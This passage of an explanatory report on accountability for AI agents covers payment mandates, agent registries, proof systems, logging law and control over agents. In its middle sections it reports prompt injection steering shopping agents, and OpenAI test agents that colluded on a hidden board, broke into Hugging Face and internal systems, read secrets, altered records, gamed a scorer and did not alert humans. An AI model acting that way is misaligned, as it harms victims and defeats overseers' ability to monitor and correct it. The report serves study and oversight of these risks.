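The same records can help the user. If the merchant charged $230, its own signed checkout would contradict the charge. An order for six pairs would break the condition on quantity. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that fraud systems, dispute processes and regulators need information on what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. AP2 provides good evidence on all three if somebody has kept the records. The specification doesn't cover how long anyone must keep them or how a dispute should proceed.

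It also doesn't settle who bears the loss, which depends on law and contracts. Neely (2026), in *The first agent payment was a pizza*, reports that Citi has changed its terms so that customers who give an outside agent access to their account bear the losses, even after a hack, and that Wells Fargo holds customers liable for what their agent does until they notify the bank. Under such terms, valid signatures might only confirm that the customer has to pay.

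According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), American Express has made a more generous promise to protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error. The agent must be registered and have sent American Express the customer's authenticated intent. The company has not yet published the full terms.

### Authorised but unwanted

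A purchase can satisfy every condition in a mandate and still be a mistake. If the agent enters the ID for size 9 when the user takes size 8, and she approves without noticing, every later check will pass. The same is true if she asks for the best running shoes under $200 and the agent picks a poor pair. American Express warns that it may reject claims where the customer's intent was subjective, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. Customers may most need an agent's judgment for these requests, but nobody can tell from the records whether the agent met them.

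A faulty or compromised agent can also mislead the user into signing. Because the agent drafts the mandate, it could put the title of the gold trainers beside the ID of another product from the same shop. If the trusted surface showed her only the title, she would approve it, and the merchant would find that the ID matched. A later comparison with the merchant's signed checkout would expose the mismatch, but she would already have paid. Asking for more approvals won't necessarily help. Ryan Galluzzo of NIST warns of consent exhaustion, in which people get so many approval requests that they stop paying attention to them.

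Other people can steer the agent through the text it reads. A seller might hide an instruction in a product listing that tells agents to rank the product first, an attack called prompt injection. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent this and rely on the mandate to limit the damage. Aviv and colleagues report that when researchers attacked an AP2-style shopping agent built on the protocol's first version, malicious content changed the agent's product rankings and made it leak user data despite the signed mandates.

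Aviv and colleagues examined version 0.2 of AP2 and catalogued 48 threats, eight of which they rated high-risk in at least one configuration. They demonstrated all eight in five attacks, and concluded that valid signatures alone don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted. No complete public deployment was available, so they built their own test system. Their results show that the attacks are possible, but it's hard to say how often they would succeed against a company with its own fraud checks.

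Limiting the damage is still valuable. An agent that holds a card number could spend up to the card's limit anywhere, while an agent with the sample mandate can buy one product from one shop. But a mandate this narrow leaves the agent almost nothing to decide. If the user lets it choose among fifty products and ten shops, it becomes more useful, but a seller who can influence it also has more to gain. To find out afterwards why it chose one product over another, an investigator would need the agent's trace, including the listings it read, and the mandates and receipts don't contain that trace.

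### Delegation beyond shopping

AP2 is a specialised case of a more general idea that South and colleagues set out in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They extend the standards behind "Sign in with Google" buttons to agents. One credential identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a third links the two and states what the agent may do for the user. A website could check these credentials before letting an agent read a calendar, file a form or buy something.

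South and colleagues give the agent its own credential, whereas AP2 identifies it only by a key and leaves decisions about which agents to trust to other systems, which might include national or on-chain registries. But AP2 adds a link to a particular transaction and signed receipts from the other side, so the evidence doesn't come only from the user and her agent.

AP2's designers expect that others could use mandates outside payments, but the limits would be much the same. For example, a mandate that let the law firm's assistant write only to Alice would not stop it from sending her the wrong client's file, unless the mandate also listed the permitted attachments.

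NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of agents and asked for public comments. Standards were less mature than they usually are when it begins such work. NIST wants to establish baseline requirements for identifying agents, telling them apart from people and showing who delegated what to them. It is also considering how to give agents only the access they need, and only when they need it. It received about 650 responses by email, according to Biometric Update. Most respondents preferred to adapt existing standards, but a smaller group wanted something more radical. The process covers both workplace and consumer agents, but it has not yet produced a rule that a shop could apply.

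The Legal Context Protocol and x401 are attempts to fill gaps in AP2 by adding contract terms, recourse and proof of authority. AP2 also has no escrow for the purchase price.

### Announcements and actual use

More than 60 companies were working with Google on AP2 when it launched, according to IBM's *AI gets a wallet*. Google and Mastercard have also developed Verifiable Intent, a companion standard for recording what a user authorised. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a live purchase using Verifiable Intent, in which an agent bought one cup of coffee. In September 2026 Mastercard announced that an agent had booked a coffee tasting for a customer of Denmark's Danske Bank, on Mastercard's own booking site. Neither announcement mentions AP2. In October American Express published its own framework for recording customers' intent, which had no live integrations,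 according to ABC Money.

There is little independent evidence of use. The most direct evidence on AP2 itself is that Aviv and colleagues could not find a complete public deployment in August. For agent purchases in general, Neely cites figures that Uber gave investors. In Halloween week, agents from outside companies ordered four rides and about 500 Uber Eats deliveries out of roughly 320 million orders, or fewer than two in a million. Uber's customers may not be typical, and the count excludes orders from any agents that Uber runs itself.

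Neely also describes a British trial in which an agent bought nine small pizzas from Papa Johns by bank transfer. The agent belonged to Papa Johns, so the seller's software shaped the conversation and the options the customer saw. A signed mandate could show that the customer approved the order, but not whether an agent working for the customer would have recommended it.

Weak demand may also be holding adoption back. In an August survey by the payments company NMI, which ABC Money cites, 58% of respondents worried that an agent might buy the wrong item and 60% worried about overspending. Karen Webster, the chief executive of PYMNTS, says in the company's article *Mastercard Helps Danske Bank With Denmark-First Agentic Transaction* that its data show consumers becoming less interested in delegating authority to AI even as they use it more.

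## Registering agents: sealed identities in China and Binding Agent ID

A shop that accepts AP2 mandates still needs a way to decide which agents to trust, such as a register of agents. China plans to launch a national system that would record who is behind each agent but hide the name from everyone the agent deals with. Binding Agent ID, a prototype by researchers in Shenzhen and Singapore, also records which program the agent runs, so that others can check that nobody has replaced it.

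### Separating the name from the agent

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the Chinese system and calls its method split-knowledge binding. One government body holds people's identities and another holds the list of agents each person runs, so neither has both. The Ministry of Public Security, which already operates a national service for verifying people online, holds the identities. The State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency, holds the list of agents.

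Suppose a man in Shanghai wants to register an agent that sells second-hand cameras. He opens the State Information Center's app, which sends him to the ministry's service for a face scan. The ministry tells the Center only that he is a real, verified person, and adds a reference number. That number stays the same whenever he deals with the Center, but the ministry would give any other organisation a different one, so the Center can't use it to follow him elsewhere. The Center then issues him an identifier without learning his name. He goes through this check only once. (Companies use the national business register instead of a face scan.)

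Next he installs the connector, a small program from the Center, on his own computer. His agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the secret one. The Center records the public key and signs a credential that links that key to the man's identifier. The credential contains neither his name nor the reference number. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which administers the .cn domain, gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address. If he wants a second agent, he registers another key.

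When the agent contacts an online marketplace that requires a credential, the connector generates a new proof that a verified person stands behind the agent. The marketplace checks the proof and keeps a record. It receives the agent's address and any attributes the proof discloses, but not the man's name or identifier. Services that have no need to identify who is behind an agent can accept it without a proof.

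### Who can join the pieces

If the agent takes a buyer's money and sends no camera, the buyer cannot find out for herself who owns it, however good her evidence is. She has to persuade a court or the police to trace the owner. They first order the State Information Center to hand over the agent's reference number, then order the ministry to match the number to a name, which it does without learning which agent was involved. Nobody tells the Center the name or notifies the owner.

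The trace gives the buyer thin identity, but she also needs the marketplace's record to show that this agent made the fraudulent sale. He and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can do harm without leaving such a record, and that agents that share a connector may also share a key, so investigators couldn't tell which one acted.

The registered name may also be the wrong person's. Real-name schemes have always produced a black market in verified accounts, and He and colleagues expect one here too. Because the ministry checks each person only once, a swindler could pay a student to do one face scan and then register any number of agents in the student's name. Even a correct trace would then lead to the student, who probably couldn't repay the buyer.

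### Private from companies, but not from the state

He et al. disagree with companies that sell identity systems for agents, which mostly assume that no agent should be anonymous. They argue that a victim needs a defendant, but that the owner's name doesn't have to be visible to every shop. Monitoring, reputation and technical restrictions are useful, but they don't give the victim anyone to sue. Owners also have good reasons to keep their names from platforms, which have a long record of exploiting personal information.

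The design does protect owners from companies. A marketplace that never had the owner's name can't sell it, leak it or hand it over under a court order. Someone who broke into just the ministry's database or just the Center's couldn't match owners to agents, because the first doesn't list agents and the second doesn't list names. The design does less to hide what an agent does. The agent's public address is the same everywhere, so shops can pool their records of it, and an agent that books one family's dental appointments will soon reveal who that family is.

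The main objection is that both agencies belong to the same state. No technical control prevents them from answering an improper request or, if the law allowed it, tracing in bulk. The Center can also see every agent that one person has registered, and needs only the ministry's answer to link them all to a name. He and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and reply that the design is defensible only where courts or other bodies credibly constrain the tracing authority. They decline to say whether China is such a place and, as staff of the agencies concerned, may not be well placed to answer.

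They also argue that two separate orders leave two paper trails. These trails are less useful than they might be, because nobody can currently combine the two agencies' logs. Anyone who held both logs could also identify people. An inspector could still compare the number of requests at each agency with the number of legal orders, which might expose tracing in bulk but probably not a single improper trace. He and colleagues recommend an independent oversight body, expiry dates on tracing powers and published statistics, which the system does not include.

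Cryptography could protect names more strongly. In a threshold scheme, several parties hold shares of a key, and nobody can recover a name unless enough of them cooperate, say three out of five. He and colleagues concede that this would resist abuse better than their own design. They didn't use it because the ministry's service doesn't work that way and the agent system comes with no mandate to rebuild it. They add that the state would in practice appoint all five parties. That may be true in China, but another country could give shares to a court and an independent regulator.

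Hadfield and colleagues describe a similar arrangement that came out of a workshop in August 2026 and involves no state agency. A third-party registry would give each agent a pseudonymous identifier, like a number plate, and a neutral party would hold sensitive details in escrow until legal process required their release. A shop could ignore the identifier, check only that it exists, or ask the registry for more, such as what the agent is allowed to do. Industry could start without new legislation. But if one company held both the names and the list of agents, a single break-in or court order would be enough to link the two.

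### What has been built in China

According to He and colleagues, the system is complete and works in internal tests, and its public launch was due in the third quarter of 2026. There seems to be no public report of a launch. They give no figures on registrations, failures or traces, but they have published the questions they plan to answer, including how often authorities use the tracing power. They promise not to treat zero traces as proof that the system deters misuse, since zero could also mean that few people use the system.

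Outsiders cannot reproduce any of this, because the system is closed and the state operates it. The first author runs a company that helped build it and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it, and his co-authors work for the public bodies involved. Registration is voluntary under current law, so the system's reach will depend on how many services require a credential.

China has several other schemes under way. At a conference in Beijing in July, officials presented seven national standards for connecting agents and issued more than 2,000 identity codes (Lin and Zhang, *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection*, 2026). In October CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud launched a platform that gives agents a "digital passport" based on domain names and certificates (IT168, *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台*, 2026). The country's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for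 standards on agent identifiers but doesn't yet prescribe how to authenticate agents (Biometric Update, *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*). It is unclear how the sealed identities will fit with any of these.

### Proving which program ran

The State Information Center registers an agent's key but not its program, so the camera seller could rewrite his agent and keep using the same key. A thief who copied the key could use it too. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aims to close this gap by making the program part of the identity.

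Binding Agent ID builds an agent's identifier from a hash of its code, a hash of its configuration file, the owner's identifier and a readable name. The configuration file contains the agent's security rules and a template of the owner's face. The owner first proves, without disclosing her name, that an approved institution has checked who she is. She then registers the agent on a blockchain under her own account. Anyone can look up which agents belong to that account.

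To show that the registered code is what actually ran, the agent uses a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of data that convinces people a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Someone could prove, for instance, that she knows a file with a certain hash without showing anyone the file. A zero-knowledge virtual machine applies the idea to whole programs. It runs a program, records each step and turns the steps into equations that hold only if every step followed the code. From these it generates a proof that others can check without running the program themselves. The proof establishes that

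$$P(x_{pub}, x_{prv}) = y \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Commit}(P) = C_P,$$

where $P$ is the program, $x_{pub}$ the inputs that everyone can see, $x_{prv}$ the hidden inputs, $y$ the output, and $C_P$ the fingerprint of the code in the register. If someone changes the code, the fingerprint no longer matches, and a stolen key is no help.

A session in Binding Agent ID begins with a proof that the face in front of the camera resembles the stored template. A second proof shows that the configuration file matches the register. After that, each turn of the conversation gets its own proof, which includes a check of the previous proof, so nobody can drop, repeat or reorder a turn unnoticed. The agent must also use records of TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic, to prove that outside information, such as an answer from OpenAI's server, came from its stated source and that nobody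 altered it on the way.

A weakness of the face check is that its proof covers only the comparison between two lists of 128 numbers, one from the camera and one from the file, and not the camera itself. Lin and colleagues assume that an attacker may control the computer the agent runs on. If that attacker can read the stored template, they could pass the check by submitting it as the fresh scan, because the two lists would be identical.

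### What the proofs cost

Lin and colleagues tested a prototype on a computer with an Apple M1 chip and 16 GB of memory:

| Step | Running the program | Generating the proof | Size of the proof | Checking the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face match | 9 ms | 15.00 s | 238 KB | 14 ms |
| Configuration check | 13 ms | 31.35 s | 488 KB | 28 ms |
| Turn 1 | 17 ms | 40.14 s | 737 KB | 43 ms |
| Turn 2 | 19 ms | 37.68 s | 987 KB | 74 ms |
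| Turn 3 | 15 ms | 38.29 s | 1,236 KB | 93 ms |

The agent needed about 162 seconds to generate proofs for three turns, using programs that ran in less than a tenth of a second. A shop could check the result almost at once, but a customer would have to wait for the proofs. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues say that the final proof stays the same size however long the session lasts, but in their tests it grew by about 250 KB at every step. If proving time and proof size kept growing at these rates, a session of 100 turns would need more than an hour of proving and end with a proof of about 25 MB, though faster hardware would shorten the wait.

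Registration has a separate cost in gas, the unit in which the Ethereum blockchain charges for computation. On a test network, registering a user took 390,325 gas and registering an agent took 507,763, compared with 21,000 for a simple transfer of ether. Updating an agent took about 129,000. The dollar cost depends on the price of gas at the time.

### The language model is outside the proof

None of these proofs covers the language model's computation. In Binding Agent ID, the agent sends a prompt to a model on another company's servers and receives text back. The proof covers the harness, and the TLS check identifies the server that answered, but neither shows which model ran there or how it arrived at its answer. Extending the proof to the model would take far more computation. The prototype took 15 seconds to prove a comparison of two short lists (though much of that is probably fixed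 overhead), and a large model performs billions of operations for each token.

If the law firm's email assistant had used Binding Agent ID when it sent the client's file to a newspaper, every proof would have been valid. The right owner had started it, its code matched the register, and the model's reply came from OpenAI's server. That reply contained a request to email the file, and the harness carried it out as its code required. The proofs would help the client rule out a stolen key or a secretly altered harness, but they would not be evidence that the assistant had behaved well.

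Prompt injection gets through in the same way. If a web page contains a hidden instruction, the TLS check will confirm that the page is authentic, because the instruction is part of the page. Lin and colleagues say that binding an agent to its owner prevents others from hijacking it with commands, which is plausible for a stranger at the keyboard but doesn't cover this case.

The proofs are more useful when the registered code contains a rule. If the harness blocks email to anyone except Alice, a valid proof shows that it applied this rule at each turn. Someone still has to read the code beforehand and decide whether the rule is good. The owner could also use another program on the same machine to send email without any proof.

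Hardware attestation is a faster way to establish which program is running. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, designed to stop even the computer's operator from reading or changing its contents. When a program loads there, the processor computes its hash and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. A customer who knows the expected hash can check the signature. If the provider also loads the model's weights into the protected area, the signature can cover them too. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, which depends on mathematics, attestation requires the customer to trust the manufacturer and the chip's security. Even a perfect attestation can't show what an opaque model will produce next, only that particular weights produced a particular output.

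### A different model under the same name

Without attestation, a customer has only the provider's word for which model answered, and the provider can save money by substituting a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could store the model's weights at lower precision, send a random share of requests to a different model, or recognise test questions and answer those with the genuine model. Some substitutions may have an innocent cause, such as an overloaded server, but if the provider doesn't disclose them, the customer's tests of the advertised model no longer apply to the one she is using.

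An auditor can ask the service many questions and compare the answers with what the advertised model would probably write. This is harder when the provider substitutes another model for only some requests. If it does so for 5% of them, an auditor who asks 60 questions has about a 95% chance of getting at least one substituted answer ($1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$), but still has to recognise it. Honest providers also change the output, for example by adding hidden instructions or adjusting how randomly the model picks its words.

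*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, proposes a way to distinguish substitution from honest differences in settings. Honest settings tend to make the whole batch of answers slightly more or less typical of the model. Substitution adds individual answers that remain very unlikely even after the auditor allows for that shift, so the test focuses on the most unlikely answers. The company reports that the method detects low rates of substitution with few questions, keeps false alarms under control across a range of honest providers, and outperforms two kinds of earlier test. These are the company's own results, partly on mixtures it constructed. The auditor presumably also needs a trusted copy of the model, or something close to it, to judge which answers are unlikely, and few outsiders have one for a closed model.

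Such a test could catch a dishonest provider, but it couldn't show which model wrote the request to email the client's file. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes trusted hardware as a possible way to prove integrity if providers adopt it. A provider that swaps models to save money is unlikely to adopt it unless customers insist.

### Starting again with a clean record

ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard also known as "Trustless Agents", is more open, since anyone can register an agent and no single company has to maintain the records. It also provides registries for feedback on agents and for checks of their work. But as Lin and colleagues point out, the standard mainly addresses whether an agent is technically valid, and doesn't tie its actions to a person who is liable. A bad record is attached only to the identifier, so the owner can escape it by abandoning that identifier.

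Suppose an agent with an excellent record can steal $1,000 from a customer. A new registration costs $5, and the replacement agent will earn $200 less than the old one while it builds a record. The owner gains $795 by taking the money and starting again. Reputation deters theft only when the gain is smaller than the cost of a new identity plus the income lost while rebuilding. A market can increase that loss by refusing to give newcomers large jobs, but honest newcomers then lose income too. An owner may also rebuild a record faster by registering twenty agents that give one another good reviews.

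Registering owners as well as agents makes it harder for an owner to escape a bad record by creating a new agent. In Binding Agent ID, a customer can see that a new agent belongs to the same account as one that cheated last month, without knowing the owner's name. This works only if the identity check prevents one person from opening a second account.

China's sealed identities give customers no such help. He and colleagues admit that a platform can ban an agent but not its owner, who can register another. The State Information Center can block all of an owner's agents without knowing the owner's identity, and services that check credentials will then reject the agents' next calls. It is supposed to do so only at the formal request of an authorised government agency, but He and colleagues say that nobody has settled which agencies qualify or how an owner could appeal. A marketplace would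 therefore need to persuade an official before it could get rid of a cheat, though officials could shut down someone's agents without its agreement.

A less drastic remedy would be to give each marketplace its own pseudonym for each owner. The marketplace could then refuse the camera seller's next agent without learning his name, and other sites couldn't use the pseudonym to follow him. The ministry's service already generates such numbers for the organisations that use it, but the agent system doesn't pass one to the marketplace. The seller could still return by paying somebody else to register for him.

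## Logs held by the developer: two incidents and the EU logging duty

A victim can use a register to find an agent's owner, but the company that runs the agent usually holds the log. In July 2026 OpenAI was recording a large group of its agents in detail while they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until a week after it had ended.

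### Three alerts at OpenAI

The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI runs such tests without some of its usual safeguards, to measure what its models can do. It meant to keep these agents apart from one another and off the internet. Some of them had tasks that nobody could complete as set. They began exchanging messages on an improvised board, and from 11 to 13 July hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face together.

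OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble well before that. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that an internal team noticed an agent using a message board in May. On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and an improvised board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, a second alert led responders to discover that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. But according to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or what the agents' messages meant. The tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later the agents had a new board.

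The third alert came on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. It concerned activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody saw a link to Hugging Face. The monitoring tool raised it at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. (All three alerts fell on a weekend, which may or may not have mattered.)

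The records therefore existed during the attack. The transcripts contained the agents' actions and reasoning, and the messages were on OpenAI's own servers, but nobody was reading them closely enough to stop it. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, but had mostly used it on internal coding work rather than on research tests.

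OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Outsiders cannot check this claim, and warning signs are easier to recognise in hindsight. The June alert reached people, and they let the run continue, so a change in OpenAI's rules may matter more than the new software. Staff who receive a page are now expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

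### How the two companies found the connection

Hugging Face had its own records. It detected the intruder, contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July. It later counted more than 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. It could tell that an AI agent was responsible but did not publicly identify the agent's owner. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

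On 20 July, the companies compared their records and found that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found an OpenAI hostname. Neither company's records alone had been enough to show the connection.

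Hugging Face may also have had some trouble with unread alerts. The attack peaked over a weekend, and the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists as one improvement that a serious signal now pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

### What the investigators reconstructed

OpenAI invited researchers from two nonprofits, METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. It found that roughly 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6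 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

The investigators also found evidence of the agents' reasoning in the transcripts. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents tried to.

With two sources, the investigators could test whether their records were complete, much as Zhao and colleagues recommend for the law firm's mail gateway. They picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had small gaps, they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the activity itself. The agents had altered some of the records, though Wijk and colleagues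 found only small changes. OpenAI maintains that the logs its own monitors read were unaffected.

The investigators and OpenAI gave different accounts of the motive. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's August report still describes agents looking for solutions online. Both sides had access to OpenAI's records, so even a nearly complete log did not settle why the agents broke in.

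### Too much to read

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. They used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI in six days. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

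The agents that did the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One described a disguised attempt to insert malicious code into Hugging Face's software without making clear that the attempt was deceptive. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra says the investigators do not think the model deceived them but cannot confirm this.

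A company that wants to catch an attack in progress faces the same problem with less time. Its staff can hardly read everything, so software has to choose what they see. The software may miss the important part or raise so many alarms that staff stop taking them seriously. However, monitoring is easier than the investigators' task was, because the software only has to detect that agents are doing something they should not, without explaining why, to justify a pause.

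### An inquiry on OpenAI's terms

The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, but invited them back after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the training in May, when agents had first used message boards, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Nearly all the transcripts the investigators reviewed date from 7 July or later.

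The two sides also agreed that the investigation would not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident. The investigators could not examine why the June alert had led to so little action, so OpenAI's own report remains the main public account of that decision. They could not run the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it, and their remit did not include how training had produced the behaviour. They never found out why a large share of the agents had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

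OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general terms of the arrangement. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. They took no payment apart from the computing credits.

The Indian Express criticises OpenAI for dictating the terms, limiting the scope and allowing the researchers in for only a few days. A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI had invited the researchers into its offices. Wijk and colleagues concede part of the criticism in a footnote. They write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. These considerations affected how they drafted and redacted the report, but they stand by their findings.

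The findings look fairly independent, since they contradict OpenAI on the motive and include much that embarrasses the company. The restrictions on what the investigators could ask are a more serious problem. Hugging Face might reasonably want to know whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents in June, but the investigators had agreed not to answer that. METR itself had asked for more in July, when it wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

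Public authorities can demand records without the developer's invitation. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. According to the AI Incident Database, on 25 September outside researchers at Parse published a technical reconstruction of some of the events, which OpenAI called consistent with activity it was already investigating.

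OpenAI has since given outsiders more access, though still on negotiated terms. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside the company for four months. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. He welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the same complaint and adds that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

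### Services Australia and the case for victims' own records

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to infrastructure behind a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers the country's welfare payments. OpenAI knew about this in August but the agency learned of it only when OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September. McMullen concludes in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test* that governments need to hold their own records rather than rely on an account from the vendor whose agent was involved. She runs a company that sells control systems for agents, so she has an interest in this conclusion.

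The Hugging Face case supports her. The victim detected and contained the attack with its own records while the developer was unaware of it. A victim without such records depends on the developer to learn that anything happened and to find out what the agent saw or copied. US Representative Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express that reporting such incidents is still voluntary, and he wants to make it mandatory.

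It isn't clear whether the Australian portal's own logs captured the access. If they did, nobody recognised what it was, and a second log would have helped only if someone had read it. If they didn't, the agency has little to compare with OpenAI's account. The delay makes this worse, because an organisation that deletes its server logs after two months would have had nothing left from June by the time OpenAI called.

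McMullen also wants a trail signed at each step, so that an auditor can verify it without relying on the agent or its supplier. A government can require this of companies whose agents it uses, but OpenAI's agent was not working for Services Australia. When an agent is uninvited, the agency can record only what happens on its own servers, such as when each request arrived, what address it came from and what the servers sent back. The agency could establish from those records what the agent took, but it would still need the developer's trace, and a legal right to see it, to learn whose agent it was, what instructions it had and whether it had tried the same thing elsewhere.

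### Who must keep a log under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logging, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used for recruitment, credit scoring, policing and border control, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Under the Act, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A "deployer" is an organisation or person using the system professionally. If a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants, that company is the provider and the employer that uses it is the deployer.

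Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must include events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that help the provider and the deployer monitor the system in use. The Act gives no further detail for most systems. For example, it doesn't specify that an agent's log must contain every tool call with its arguments and result. But if a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, its logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

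Article 19 requires the provider to keep whichever of these logs it controls, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. If the program that ranks applicants runs on the software company's servers, the employer may have no log.

A rejected applicant has no right under these articles to see the log. She can ask the employer to explain what part the system played in the decision, and a public authority can ask the provider for the log. If she first suspects discrimination after eight months, the provider may already have deleted the log.

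None of the three articles requires anyone to protect a log against later changes. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. It doesn't mention logs, and the provider, which isn't an outsider, has the best opportunity to change its own logs. Cryptographic methods can make such changes detectable, but the Act doesn't require companies to use them.

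The Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, and deployers to monitor the systems they use, but it sets no general deadline for examining a log. A provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities after becoming aware of it, so the 15 days may never begin if nobody reads the log.

Most of the agents discussed so far would fall outside these duties. The list of high-risk uses does not include sending a law firm's email or buying trainers. Even a system with a listed use may not count as high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. If OpenAI had run ExploitGym in Europe, the logging articles would probably not have applied, although its agents ended up on real servers. Developers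 of the most powerful general-purpose models must also document and report serious incidents, but this separate duty does not specify what to log.

The logging duties have not yet begun. They were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but an amending law postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

### A control tower for government agents

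The United Arab Emirates plans to keep the logs of its federal AI agents in one place. According to McMullen, it aims to move half of federal services and operations to AI within two years, and its first agents already do work ranging from tax auditing to customer support. Every federal agent will have to connect to a "control tower", which will log its actions and reasoning. People and AI systems will audit these logs continuously.

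In Europe, companies will keep the logs, and an authority will ask for them when it has a reason to. In the UAE, the government would hold the logs from the start, and auditors would read them while the agents work. The UAE requirement also applies to every federal AI agent, whatever its task. If an agent supplied by a foreign company misbehaved, officials could investigate without that company's permission.

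However, the control tower's auditors could face the same difficulties as OpenAI and its investigators. An AI auditor may accept an agent's own explanation too readily. The logged reasoning is text the model generated, and it may leave out what led to an action. When an auditor raises an alarm, someone needs the authority to stop an agent that thousands of people may be using. There are no published results yet on how well any of this works.

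The control tower would also log only the government's own agents. A similar system in Australia would not have recorded OpenAI's agent, which never had to connect to anything the government controlled. If an AI tax agent in the UAE wrongly assessed a shopkeeper, she would have to ask the government for the evidence against its own agent.

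## Logs that show when they have been altered

The company or government that keeps an agent's log can usually edit it, and an edited log file looks just like an untouched one. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Each entry gets a hash that depends on the entry and everything before it, so a change anywhere in the log changes every hash from that point on.

### A chain of three entries

Suppose the law firm's email assistant leaves three entries in its provider's log:

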